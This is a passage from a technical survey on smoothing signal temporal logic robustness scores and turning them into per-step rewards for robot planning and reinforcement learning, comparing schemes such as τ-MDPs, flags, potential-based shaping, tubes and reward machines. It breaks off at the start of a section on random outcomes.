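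They also compared the scores on a reach-and-avoid task with random starting positions, using β = 1 for their own score. The average true robustness was 0.174 with their pairing and −0.120 with log-sum-exp for both operators, and each run took about 12 seconds. AGM reached only −5.467, but its runs used a different optimiser in different software and stopped after half a second, so this result is weak evidence about AGM itself.

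The formula Gilpin and colleagues published for the log-sum-exp minimum lacks the minus signs in its exponents, so as printed it gives the most credit to the best-satisfied conjunct. This error matters to anyone who programs the gradients by hand.

### How errors add up in nested formulas

Each operator in a formula introduces its own error and passes on the errors of its inputs. In *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023) bound the error of the whole formula by working outwards from the predicates. A predicate has no error unless its margin is noisy. For each operator, the procedure adds the operator's own error bound to the worst bound among its inputs.

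Take the patrol formula from the first section, "always[0,7] (eventually[0,3] A and eventually[0,3] B)", with one sample per minute and one predicate per region. "Eventually" combines 4 values, "and" combines 2 and "always" combines 8. With the sound pairing, the total error is at most

(ln 4 + ln 2 + ln 8)/β = ln(64)/β ≈ 4.16/β

or 0.42 at β = 10. The successful patrol in that example has a robustness of 0.35, so in the worst case its smooth score would be −0.07. If log-sum-exp replaces both operators, the errors of "eventually" push the score up and the others push it down. The score can then be up to 0.14 too high or 0.28 too low.

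Each operator in a formula can have its own β. A designer can use a larger value for an operator that combines many time steps, or for one whose inputs have a smaller scale than those of the other operators.

Welikala and colleagues also tested all four pairings of the approximations on four planning problems. In each problem, a simulated robot had to satisfy a formula while using little control effort. They set β = 3 and averaged the results over 50 runs from random starting controls. The table gives the results for the first problem. The true robustness of 0.34 is the sum of the reported objective and control cost.

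| Minimum | Maximum | What the sign guarantees | Smooth score | True robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp | Nothing | −0.74 | 0.18 |
| Log-sum-exp | Weighted average | Positive means satisfied | −0.77 | 0.34 |
| Weighted average | Log-sum-exp | Negative means violated | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Weighted average | Weighted average | Nothing | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The smooth scores approximate the true ones poorly. With log-sum-exp for both operators, the error bounds span 2.9, about 16 times the true robustness. With the sound pairing, the optimiser found trajectories that satisfied the formula on average, but their average smooth score was far below zero.

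The pairing that overestimates both the minimum and the maximum reached the highest true robustness in all four problems at β = 3. A score can therefore be useful for optimisation even if a positive value does not guarantee that the trajectory satisfies the specification. This matters little in planning, because computing the exact minimum and maximum on the finished trajectory takes little computation. It matters more when the score is used as a reward, since an agent that receives a positive reward for waiting just outside the goal has less reason to enter it.

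On the fourth problem, the two pairings that use the weighted average for the maximum failed on average. This may be because the weighted average has negative slopes, which can penalize the robot for approaching a goal at moments that are not yet the best one. Welikala and colleagues do not test this explanation.

When the experiment was repeated with β between 1 and 9, the pairing that overestimates robustness found satisfying trajectories at every setting. Using log-sum-exp for both operators could fail at small β but did better than the other pairing at large β. Starting the log-sum-exp optimization from the other pairing's solution raised the average robustness by 46% on one problem and by less than 2% on the other three.

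### Choosing β and changing it during training

The delivery robot's successful trajectory shows the effects of setting β too low and too high. The table gives the trajectory's score under the sound pairing and the goal conjunct's share of the credit at the final "and". The true robustness is 0.3, and the clearance conjunct is 0.1 m lower than the goal conjunct.

| β | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
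| Smooth score | −1.23 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| Share of credit for the goal | 29% | 32% | 29% | 5% | 0.005% |

If β is too small, the score does not match the requirement. At β = 1 and β = 3, the robot gets a negative score for doing what the designer asked, and it could raise the score by improving moments that already have plenty of margin. If β is too large, the score is accurate, but the shadowing returns and the credit switches abruptly between conjuncts. As one of two conjuncts drops below the other, its share of the credit rises from 10% to 90% while the difference between them changes by about 4.4/β. This is 0.44 m at β = 10 but only 4.4 cm at β = 100, so a small change in the trajectory can send the next gradient step in a different direction.

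The right value of β depends on the units of the margins. Setting β = 10 with margins in metres has the same effect as setting β = 0.1 with margins in centimetres, so the designer should scale the predicates before choosing β.

Smoothing also gives little credit for improving a conjunct that is far from the worst. In the earlier example, the untrained robot had a goal margin of −3 and learned to raise its clearance margin from −0.2 to 0.3, which left the minimum unchanged. Log-sum-exp raises the score for this improvement by 0.023 at β = 1 and by less than a trillionth at β = 10. A gradient method that rescales its steps might use even a small slope, but a model-free agent can't detect so small a difference amid the random variation between episodes. To give a second conjunct 10% of the credit when it is g metres better than the worst, β has to be about 2.2/g, which is 0.8 for the initial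 gap of 2.8 m in this example.

No fixed value of β suits both the start and the end of training, so designers often anneal it, starting with a small value and raising it. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as common practice in deep learning and use an S-shaped schedule in one of their examples. For the delivery robot, β could start at about 1. Its final value depends on the error the designer will accept. The formula's total error is at most (ln 2 + ln 5)/β ≈ 2.3/β, so a β above about 46 guarantees an error below 0.05 m.

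Annealing is easy for a planner, which recomputes everything at each iteration. In reinforcement learning, it changes the reward for the same behaviour, so a critic trained on the old rewards and the rewards in stored experience become slightly wrong. The designer can raise β in a few stages instead of continuously, and recompute the scores of stored trajectories at each stage. Progress should be measured by true robustness, because under the sound pairing a rising β usually raises the smooth score even if the robot's behaviour stays the same.

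Large values of β also cause numerical trouble. With β = 46 and a goal margin of −5, a program would have to compute e²³⁰, which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks usually use. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest exponent from every exponent before taking exponentials, then add it back after taking the logarithm.

### Computing the score in parallel

A training run may compute robustness and its gradient millions of times. STLCG processed each signal backwards, one time step at a time, so it was slow on long signals. Its successor, Kapoor and colleagues' STLCG++, computes all the steps at once with a mask, a table of ones and zeros that selects which entries count. The idea comes from transformers, the neural networks behind current language models.

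Suppose a program needs the robustness of "eventually[0,2] goal" at steps 0, 1 and 2 of the recorded trajectory. STLCG++ copies the goal margins into one column for each starting step, and the mask removes the entries outside the time interval:

| Step | Start at 0 | Start at 1 | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | – | – |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | – |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.4 |
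| Maximum | −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The program fills the gaps with a large negative number so that they can't affect the maximum, then takes the maximum of all the columns at the same time. For "always", it fills the gaps with a large positive number and takes the minimum.

Kapoor and colleagues timed both versions on six formulas with signals of up to 512 steps. On a graphics processor (GPU), the masks cut the median computation time by about 95% with the JAX library and 85% with PyTorch. The masked version was usually faster on an ordinary processor too, but with JAX the "until" formula took about nine times as long with masks as without. Memory is probably the cause, because the table grows with the square of the signal's length, and "until" needs a three-dimensional table that grows with the cube.

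Masks also remove an error in the weighted average, whose result depends on whether a program combines the values all at once or one at a time. Log-sum-exp gives the same result either way. At β = 10, the weighted average gives the maximum of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as 0.258 when the program combines all three together, 0.247 when it starts with 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.272 when it starts with 0.2 and 0.1. A step-by-step program therefore gives some moments less credit because it reads them earlier, and on a long signal this happens hundreds of times.

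STLCG++ can also smooth the edges of the mask, which gives the score a gradient with respect to the time bounds a and b. Kapoor and colleagues used this to find the interval that best fits recorded data and to adjust a time window along with a planned path. When the score is used as a reward, the time bounds are usually part of what the designer wants, and an optimiser that can change them may relax the deadline instead of meeting it.

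*GradSTL* (2025) focuses more on correctness than speed. According to the paper, earlier differentiable implementations cover only part of STL or rely on assumptions such as samples being evenly spaced in time. GradSTL covers all of STL on any finite signal, comes with a formal proof that it follows the definitions, and works as a loss function in PyTorch.

### Training policies with smoothed scores

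An early test of smoothing in reinforcement learning comes from Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Their method, temporal logic policy search, differentiates the score but needs no model of the dynamics. They used a close relative of STL without time bounds. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy 40 times and record the trajectories.
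2. Move each recorded trajectory in the direction that raises its smoothed robustness, but only a short way, so that the robot could still plausibly follow it.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the improved trajectories.
4. Update the policy, giving more weight to the original runs that are most likely under this distribution.

Li and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and then trained a car to visit three goals in order without returning to any of them. Each episode had 200 steps. The car satisfied the easier task after about 30 iterations (1,200 episodes) and the harder one after about 50 (2,000 episodes). During training, the car could drive through the obstacle but lost reward according to how deep it went. They found that this helped more than ending the episode at contact with a single penalty.

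They compared their method with relative entropy policy search, an older algorithm given the unsmoothed robustness at the end of each episode. The two did about equally well on the easier task, but the new method learned faster and reached a better policy on the harder one. This is weak evidence for smoothing, because the algorithms differ in more than the score. Larger values of β, which smooth less, gave faster learning and higher true robustness, though the gains shrank as β grew. On these tasks, the agent therefore seems to have gained more from an accurate score than from spreading credit widely.

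The paper merges all the exponentials in its smoothed score for the easier task into a single sum, on the grounds that the intermediate logarithms cancel. They cancel between nested minimums but not between a minimum and a maximum, so the printed formula wrongly requires the car to be at the goal at every step instead of at some step. The paper doesn't show whether the experiments used this version.

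Li and colleagues also claim that smoothing leaves the best policy unchanged once β is large enough. A counterexample has two conjuncts with margins x and 2 − 2x, where the designer can choose x. The true minimum is highest at x = 2/3. The log-sum-exp minimum is highest at x = 2/3 − ln(2)/(3β), which is 0.644 at β = 10 and approaches 2/3 only as β goes to infinity. In general, an agent that maximises the smoothed score learns a slightly different policy.

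More recent work often differentiates through the dynamics too. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) trains a controller with a memory of past states. It simulates the system for a batch of tasks, computes the average robustness minus a penalty for control effort, and backpropagates the gradient through every time step to the controller's weights. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) also uses smooth approximations and differentiable dynamics to compute the gradient of robustness with respect to a policy's actions.

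In these methods, gradients can vanish or explode over long trajectories, whatever the value of β. The effect of an early action on a late state is a product with one factor for each step in between. If every factor is 0.9, this effect shrinks to 0.5% of its size after 50 steps, and if every factor is 1.1, it grows more than a hundredfold.

Other researchers use the gradient to guide a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a trajectory through many small corrections. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) guides its policy with a differentiable approximation of robustness. Kapoor and colleagues added robustness gradients to the corrections of a model that generates 80-step trajectories. They tested two formulas with 128 samples each, and the trajectories satisfied them 52% and 63% of the time. They do not report rates for the same model without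 guidance, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

None of these studies reports a direct test of smoothing for model-free learning, which would train one algorithm on the plain minimum and on smoothed versions with several values of β, then compare how often the resulting policies satisfy the formula. Until such a test is reported, a designer with a model-free agent can start with the exact minimum and maximum and try smoothing only if several conjuncts or moments have values close to the worst one. Log-sum-exp is also useful because its sum over time steps can be split into a separate reward for each step.

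## Turning a whole-trajectory score into a reward for each step

Most reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward after every action, and robustness does not fit this pattern for two reasons. It is not defined until the trajectory covers the formula's horizon, so none of the delivery robot's first three actions has a score of its own. The right action also depends on what happened earlier. If the robot is 2 m from the goal and has already been there, it only has to keep clear of the person, but otherwise it still has to reach the goal by step 4.

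The best action also depends on the time left. Aksaray and colleagues give the example of an agent at x = 2 that must reach x > 3 before a deadline. It has to head straight for the region if only one step is left, but at the start of the mission the best policy may first lead it further away.

To give a reward at every step, a designer has to decide how to score an unfinished trajectory and include in the state everything that score depends on.

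### A single reward at the end

The simplest scheme gives the agent a reward of 0 after every action except the last, and the full robustness after the last action. The delivery robot receives 0, 0, 0 and 0.3, so without discounting its return equals its robustness.

The drawback is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to the result. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object that such a reward influences every state in the episode equally. If the robot makes three good moves and one careless move past the person, the score doesn't show which move to change. The agent can find out only by comparing many episodes, which gets harder as episodes get longer. Discounting adds to the problem. With γ = 0.99, the return at the first step includes less than 1% of a reward given at the end of a 500-step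 episode.

The final reward also depends on the whole trajectory, so an agent that observes only its current position can't predict it. This scheme still needs a state that includes information about earlier steps, or a policy with memory.

### Adding recent history to the state

Aksaray and colleagues solve both problems for formulas with a single outer operator, "eventually[0,T] φ" or "always[0,T] φ". In their τ-MDP, the agent's state consists of the current state and the τ − 1 states before it, where

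τ = ⌈(horizon of φ) / Δt⌉ + 1

Δt is the length of a time step, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. These τ states are just enough to compute the robustness of the inner formula φ, so every step after the first few has a score. If φ contains no temporal operators, its horizon is 0 and τ = 1, so the state is unchanged. In the patrol formula "always[0,7] (eventually[0,3] A and eventually[0,3] B)", the inner horizon is 3 minutes, so τ = 4 with one-minute steps.

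The robustness of the whole formula is the maximum or minimum of these inner scores, but Q-learning maximises a sum. Log-sum-exp bridges the gap, because it replaces a maximum with the logarithm of a sum. The logarithm is an increasing function, so leaving it out doesn't change how single trajectories rank, although it does matter when outcomes are random, as the next section explains. The reward after each step is then

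- e^(βρ) for "eventually[0,T] φ"
- −e^(−βρ) for "always[0,T] φ"

where ρ is the robustness of φ on the latest τ states. If the delivery robot had only one of its two requirements at a time, it would earn these rewards at β = 10:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eventually goal" | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.00005 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| "Always clearance" | ≈ 0 | −0.0009 | −0.050 | −0.007 | −0.00005 |

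The best moment dominates the first row and the worst moment dominates the second, as in the standard semantics. But the robot earns almost nothing for moving from 4 m to 2 m away from the goal, so the reward gives little guidance before the first success. The sum can also reverse a ranking, since five steps at a goal margin of 0.3 give a total reward of 100, while a single step at 0.4 gives 55.

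A larger β makes a reversal less likely but increases the range of the rewards. Aksaray and colleagues used β = 50, at which a margin of 1.5 gives a reward of e⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10³². They note that large values of β slow Q-learning.

The τ-MDP does not help with the delivery robot's full formula, which joins two temporal requirements with "and" and so has no single outer operator. The designer could wrap the formula in "always[0,0]" without changing its meaning, but the inner horizon would then be 4 and τ would be 5, so the state would hold the entire episode and the agent would get one reward at the end.

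The main drawback is the number of states, because tabular Q-learning has to estimate a value for every action in each one. In one test, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid could stay in place or move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. With τ = 3, each state is a path through three successive cells, so the original 16 states became 676. By the same count, τ = 5 gives 31,684 states and τ = 10 gives about 479 million.

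### Replacing history with flags

Most of this history is irrelevant. To check whether the robot has visited region A in the last ten steps, a program needs only the number of steps since the last visit. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) therefore replaces the stored states with one flag for each sub-formula. A flag for a sub-formula that spans τ samples takes one of τ values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The agent's state is its ordinary state plus the flags, and standard Q-learning then works without further changes.

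A flag of this kind can act as a countdown. For "eventually[0,3] A", with τ = 4, it could be 1 if the robot was last in A one step ago, 2/3 if two steps ago, 1/3 if three steps ago, and 0 otherwise. The flag and the robot's current position together determine whether the last four samples include a visit to A. For "always[0,3] A", the flag can count how many steps in a row the robot has spent in A.

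On the 4 × 4 grid, two flags with three values each give at most 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 states, compared with 676 for the τ-MDP. With τ = 10, the flags give at most 1,600 states, compared with 479 million for the τ-MDP.

However, a flag records when a condition was met, but not by what margin. Venkataraman and colleagues use the flags to maximise an approximation of the satisfaction probability, so a robot that clips the corner of a region gets the same reward as one that drives through its centre. The method also covers only formulas with two layers of temporal operators, such as the patrol formula.

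*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) uses similar flags for the same kind of formula. It converts the task into a constrained MDP, which keeps the requirement separate from an ordinary cost that the agent minimises.

### Scoring a window of the trajectory

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh keep the state unchanged and score windows of a fixed number of steps instead of the whole trajectory. Their method applies to formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ" with no time limit on the outer operator. After the agent has acted through a window, each step in it receives as its reward the robustness of φ from that step to the end of the window. An action's reward can therefore reflect what happens shortly after it.

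Suppose the formula is "always eventually[0,2] goal" and the delivery robot has its usual goal margins of −3, −2, −1, 0.2 and 0.4. In a window covering steps 0 to 2, all three steps receive −1, the best margin in the window. In a window covering steps 2 to 4, all three receive 0.4. So step 2 receives −1 if it falls at the end of a window and 0.4 if it falls at the start, although the robot's behaviour is the same. Longer windows reduce the share of steps with this problem but also delay the rewards.

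The agent maximises the sum of these local scores, but the robustness of "always φ" is their minimum. A trajectory with one very bad moment can therefore still have a high total if many other moments are good, as with any average.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh tested the method on the cart-pole problem, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The usual reward for each step of balancing let the cart drift slowly until time ran out, which they count as reward hacking. Their formula required the pole to stay within 2° of vertical, the cart to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, and the cart's speed to eventually drop below 0.01. Early in training, the agent with 15-step windows balanced the pole for longer than an agent with the usual reward. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the windows, because the usual reward allowed 12° and 2 units and ignored speed.

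### Rewarding the change in robustness

The delivery robot can get a reward at every step without changing what it maximises. Its formula has no nested temporal operators, so a program can score the trajectory so far as if it had ended at the current step. This score, called the prefix robustness, is the smaller of the best goal margin so far and the worst clearance margin so far. The reward at each step is the change in prefix robustness since the previous step.

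| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best goal margin so far | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Worst clearance margin so far | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prefix robustness | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reward | – | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The rewards add up to 3.3, the final robustness of 0.3 minus the initial value of −3. Because the intermediate values cancel, the total for any trajectory is its final robustness minus the initial value. The agent's actions don't affect the initial value, so the trajectory with the highest total also has the highest robustness.

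For this reward, the agent's state needs only two running values, the maximum goal margin and the minimum clearance margin so far. After each step, the program updates both values and subtracts the old prefix robustness from the new one. If the agent saw only its position, it could not predict the reward. Moving from 3 m to 2 m from the goal gives a reward of 1 the first time, but nothing if the robot has already been closer. The state should also include the step number, because the best action depends on the time left.

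Nested formulas need more memory. For "always[0,7] eventually[0,3] A", the program has to keep the last three margins and the worst result of any completed window. It also needs a rule for windows that are still open.

### The guarantee behind potential-based shaping

Rewarding changes in a score is a case of potential-based reward shaping. The designer picks a function Ψ of the state, called the potential, and adds γΨ(next state) − Ψ(current state) to the original reward at every step. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is γᵀΨ(final state) − Ψ(initial state), because the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, only −Ψ(initial state) remains, whatever the agent did. The extra rewards therefore can't change which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh acknowledge this guarantee,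 but object that potential-based rewards, like traditional ones, make it hard to express complex behaviour in a structured way.

For the delivery robot, the original reward is 0.3 at the end, and the potential is the prefix robustness, which drops to 0 once the episode is over. Without discounting, the reward for the last step is 0.3 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the rewards for the earlier steps are 1, 1 and 1.2, as in the table.

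If rewards are discounted, the designer has to keep the factor γ in the formula. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a faster robot has prefix robustness −3, −1.5, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. With plain differences as rewards, the faster robot's return is 3.01 and the original robot's is 2.94, even though the original robot ends with higher robustness. With γ included, the returns are 3.15 and 3.22, so the original robot correctly ranks higher.

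The guarantee covers only the best policy. The agent may still fail to find that policy, and shadowing can still occur. Suppose the robot passes 0.3 m from the person at step 2, which makes the clearance margin −0.2. The goal margin is −1 at that point, so the prefix robustness is −1 as before, and the robot still earns 1 for the move. The penalty comes one step later, when the robot reaches the goal and earns 0.8 instead of 1.2.

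The designer can fix this delay by choosing another potential, since the guarantee holds for any function of the state. If the potential is the sum of the two running values, the agent receives 0.1 for the careless move at step 2 and 0.6 for the original move. The final reward corrects the total, so the agent still maximises robustness.

*Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) applies potential-based shaping to time window temporal logic, a related language for sequences of tasks. A neural network predicts how the trajectory will continue, so the program can score it before it ends. Ahmad proves that the shaped reward preserves the optimal policy. On a simulated lunar lander, the agent learned fastest when it combined the shaped reward with a policy that mixed a previously trained component with an adaptive one.

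### Funnels and tubes

Another way to score an unfinished trajectory is to fix a schedule in advance and reward the agent for keeping to it. In 2024, Saxena, Gorantla and Jagtap proposed using a funnel as the schedule, which is a pair of limits on robustness that tighten exponentially over time. For the delivery robot's goal margin, a lower limit of 1 − 4.5e^(−0.4t) would rise from −3.5 at step 0 to 0.09 at step 4. The recorded margins stay above this limit at every step, so the robot is on schedule. The agent needs only the current time as extra state. But a robot that waited for the person to leave and then hurried to the goal would fall outside the funnel, even if it arrived before the deadline.

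Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that funnel rewards cover only part of STL. Their own method, from September 2026, puts the limits on the robot's state instead of on its robustness. A spatiotemporal tube is a region that moves and changes size over time, built so that every trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. If the tube is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is

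k × (r(t) − distance from the robot to c(t))

where k is a positive constant. The reward is highest at the centre and negative outside the tube. If the tube is a box, the reward takes the distance to the nearer wall in each dimension, multiplies it by a constant for that dimension, and adds up the results.

The reward for a box, unlike the reward for a ball, can be positive when the robot is outside the tube. If the robot is 0.5 inside the limits in one dimension and 0.2 outside them in another, and both constants are 1, it earns +0.3. With either shape, rewards add up over time, so the agent can make up for a short excursion by staying near the centre for the rest of the episode.

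Jagabathula and colleagues trained three simulated systems with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions:

| System | Task | Time to build the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Stay in one region from 15 to 20 s, reach another between 33 and 35 s, avoid two obstacles | About 1 minute | About 1 hour |
| Cart-pole | Swing the pole up within 5 s, then move the cart to two regions in turn | About 25 s | About 15 minutes |
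| Spacecraft | Reach either of two regions between 7 and 8 s and a third between 14 and 15 s, avoid an obstacle | 0.91 s | About 15 minutes |

Jagabathula and colleagues report that all three satisfied their formulas. On the spacecraft task, the learned controller stayed within the limit on control effort, while an earlier controller calculated directly from the tube exceeded it. The cart-pole briefly left its tube and then returned, and they acknowledge that this could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting. They show example trajectories but give no success rates, so we can't tell how reliable the policies are.

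The tube makes learning easier because its designer has already made the difficult choices of when the robot reaches each region, which way it goes around an obstacle and which side of an "or" it satisfies. The reward penalizes any other solution, even one with higher robustness. If the robot can't physically follow the tube, the reward trains it toward a target it can't reach. A fixed tube works for the delivery robot if the person stands still, but not if the person walks around unpredictably.

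### Timed subgoals

*TGPO* also assigns a time to each goal, but searches for good times during training. For the formula "eventually[0,160] A and eventually[0,160] B", it might try reaching A at step 35 and B at step 120. Once the times are fixed, the formula becomes a sequence of subgoals and constraints, such as avoiding an obstacle. The agent's state includes the time, the number of subgoals completed, and flags that show whether the agent has broken a constraint or is partway through a required stay.

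At each step the agent receives 0.5 times the margin of its current subgoal. It earns 20 for completing a subgoal and another 20 for completing all the subgoals without breaking a constraint. In most of the environments it loses 3 for breaking a constraint. It also receives the formula's robustness at the end.

In each round of training, some time assignments are random, some come from a search that favours those with high returns as estimated by the critic, and the rest come from a list of the assignments with the best robustness so far. Using only the critic-guided search cut the success rate on a simple point robot from 80% to 54%, probably because, without random assignments, the search settled too early on poor times.

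The experiments covered five simulated systems, with ten formulas each and seven training runs per formula. The full method succeeded 86.46% of the time on a quadrotor and 61.57% on a four-legged robot, where most alternatives stayed below 10%. On the point robot, the τ-MDP nearly matched the full method, at 84.11% to 87.53%, but fell far behind on the other systems. The τ-MDP and the flag-based method also got much worse as the task horizon grew. The comparison favored the alternatives, which had ten attempts from each starting state and kept the best, while *TGPO* had one.

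A further test on the point robot shows which parts of the reward and state made the difference:

| Extra state | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Final robustness only | 11.73% |
| Time and flags | + penalty for broken constraints | 46.85% |
| Time and flags | + penalty and subgoal margin | 84.59% |
| Time only | + penalty and subgoal margin | 47.51% |
| None | + penalty and subgoal margin | 11.43% |
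| All | All terms | 88.99% |

In the top row, the agent has the information it needs but gets only a single reward at the end, and it fails. In the row with no extra state, it fails just as badly despite a much better reward. A designer therefore has to provide both the extra state and a better reward.

But the method replaces the robustness reward with a weighted sum whose weights are picked by hand, and the penalty for a broken constraint ranges from 1.5 to 3.5 across systems. It also excludes "or" and formulas of the form "always eventually", so it can't handle the patrol task. The experiments used at most five time variables.

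### Reward machines with STL events

A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages of a task. Specified events trigger moves between stages, and each move has a reward. The current stage becomes part of the agent's state, so the reward can depend on what the agent has already done. Two designs from 2026 combine reward machines with STL.

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), the designer specifies the reward machine, and STL formulas define its events. These events must be evaluated before the signal is complete, so the paper uses robustness intervals, which contain every value the final robustness could still take. An event can be "the lower end is at least 0", meaning the formula can no longer fail, or "the upper end is below 0", meaning it can no longer succeed.

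The delivery robot's intervals follow from its running values. Its goal margin cannot exceed 1, and its clearance margin cannot drop below −0.5.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible robustness | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Prefix robustness | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Highest possible robustness | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After step 3 the prefix robustness is positive, but the interval from −0.5 to 0.3 shows that the robot could still bump into the person. Long formulas have wide intervals for most of an episode, so Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short formulas for events and keep the long ones for judging complete episodes.

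In one test, an agent in a grid world had to pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, 12 × 12, agents with the reward machine earned a mean reward of 0.98 out of a possible 1, while those with the ordinary reward for success earned 0.20. The second group's mean and standard deviation are consistent with one success in five runs. The benefit probably comes from splitting the task into two stages, since the formulas only checked whether the agent had the key and had opened the door.

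STL played a larger role in Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' cart-pole test. The cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B. The agent earned 1 per step at first, 2 after visiting A and 10 in B. Some agents stopped near A and collected 2 per step, for a total of around 800. The researchers described this behaviour with the formula "eventually[100,200] always[0,300] x < 0" and ended the episode when it became true. All ten training runs then reached a total of about 3,000. The designer still has to choose every reward in the machine and notice the unwanted behaviour before writing a formula for it.

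Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, derive the reward machine from the formula. They translate the formula into a timed automaton, a diagram of stages with a clock for deadlines. When the formula imposes a new deadline, the machine adds an entry with its own clock to a list that is part of the agent's state. The entries' weights sum to 1. The reward at each step is a constant r times the total weight of the entries in accepting stages, the stages where the requirement is being met.

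Margins affect the reward by changing how the weight moves. In one example, the robot must eventually reach the region between 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves, return within 1 time unit. The machine counts a position on the boundary as half inside and a position at least 0.5 inside as fully inside. With r = 0.1 and the robot at 3.1, 60% of the weight counts as inside. The other 40% splits evenly between an accepting stage that tracks later departures and a new entry that stays pending until the robot returns. The accepting weight is therefore 80%, and the reward is 0.08. At the next position, 5.0, the reward falls to 0.07. At 3.8, well inside the region, it recovers only to 0.09, because a tenth of the weight has permanently missed its deadline. The robot is thus permanently penalized for staying close to the edge, even though it never left the region.

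With a discount factor of 1 − r, the highest possible return is 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with this return satisfies the formula with probability 1. A lower return is harder to interpret because the weight splits at every "and", so a policy that always breaks one of two requirements could still earn about half the maximum.

They tested the machine on five simulated control tasks, using the position of a cart, arm or hand as the signal. The position had to go above 3 and later below −3, returning to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps each time, and always stay between −6 and 6. The alternative agents received robustness as a reward at every step and had either a record of up to 500 past values or a neural network with a memory. Without the 30-step deadline, these agents matched the machine on one of the five tasks. With the deadline, they did much worse, while the machine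 satisfied the formula in all or nearly all episodes.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the machine's memory. The other agents received the current robustness at every step, not the change in it, so their return was a sum of scores over time. With that reward, the delivery robot would earn −2 − 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = −2.5 for a successful trajectory, mostly because of the time it spent on the way. Even an agent with a good memory could learn the wrong behaviour from this reward.

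The machine's list can also fill up. Bozkurt and colleagues limited it to 50 entries and, once it was full, discarded the weight of any new entry, as if the requirement had failed. A formula that starts a new deadline at nearly every step could reach this limit quickly.

### Choosing a scheme

The schemes differ in the formulas they cover, what they add to the state, and how closely the agent's return follows robustness.

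| Scheme | Formulas covered | Added state | Relation to robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward at the end | All with a finite horizon | Full history in general | Exact |
| τ-MDP | One outer "always" or "eventually" | Last τ − 1 states | Smooth approximation on a single trajectory |
| Flags | Two temporal layers | One counter per sub-formula | Approximates satisfaction probability, ignores margins |
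| Scored windows | Outer "always" or "eventually" without a time limit | None | Sum of local scores, can hide a violation |
| Changes in prefix robustness | Simple without nesting, more memory with it | Running extremes and time | Exact apart from a constant |
| Funnel | Part of STL | Time | Follows a fixed schedule for robustness |
| Tube | All, once someone has built a tube | Time | Staying inside guarantees satisfaction, other solutions earn penalties |
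| Timed subgoals | No "or", no "always eventually" | Time, progress and flags | Hand-weighted sum that includes final robustness |
| Hand-drawn reward machine | Any as events, best with short horizons | Current stage | Depends on the designer's rewards |
| Compiled reward machine | All in principle | List of clocks and weights | Maximum return guarantees satisfaction |

The change in prefix robustness is the natural choice for the delivery robot because it uses two running values and a step count to provide a reward at every step without changing the best policy. Flags suit a patrol on a small grid where only the visits matter. Timed subgoals have the strongest published results for a long sequence of goals on a complex robot, but the designer must again tune several weights. None of these studies compares all the schemes on the same tasks or tests the change in prefix robustness on its own.

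## Choosing the objective when outcomes are random

A per-step reward can follow the robustness of a single trajectory exactly. But one policy usually produces different trajectories, because wheels slip, sensors are noisy and people move around. Reinforcement learning maximises the average return, so the designer has to decide what to average. One option is expected robustness, the average robustness over the trajectories that a policy produces. Another is satisfaction probability, the chance that a trajectory satisfies the formula, which is the average of a score that is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

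### When the two objectives disagree

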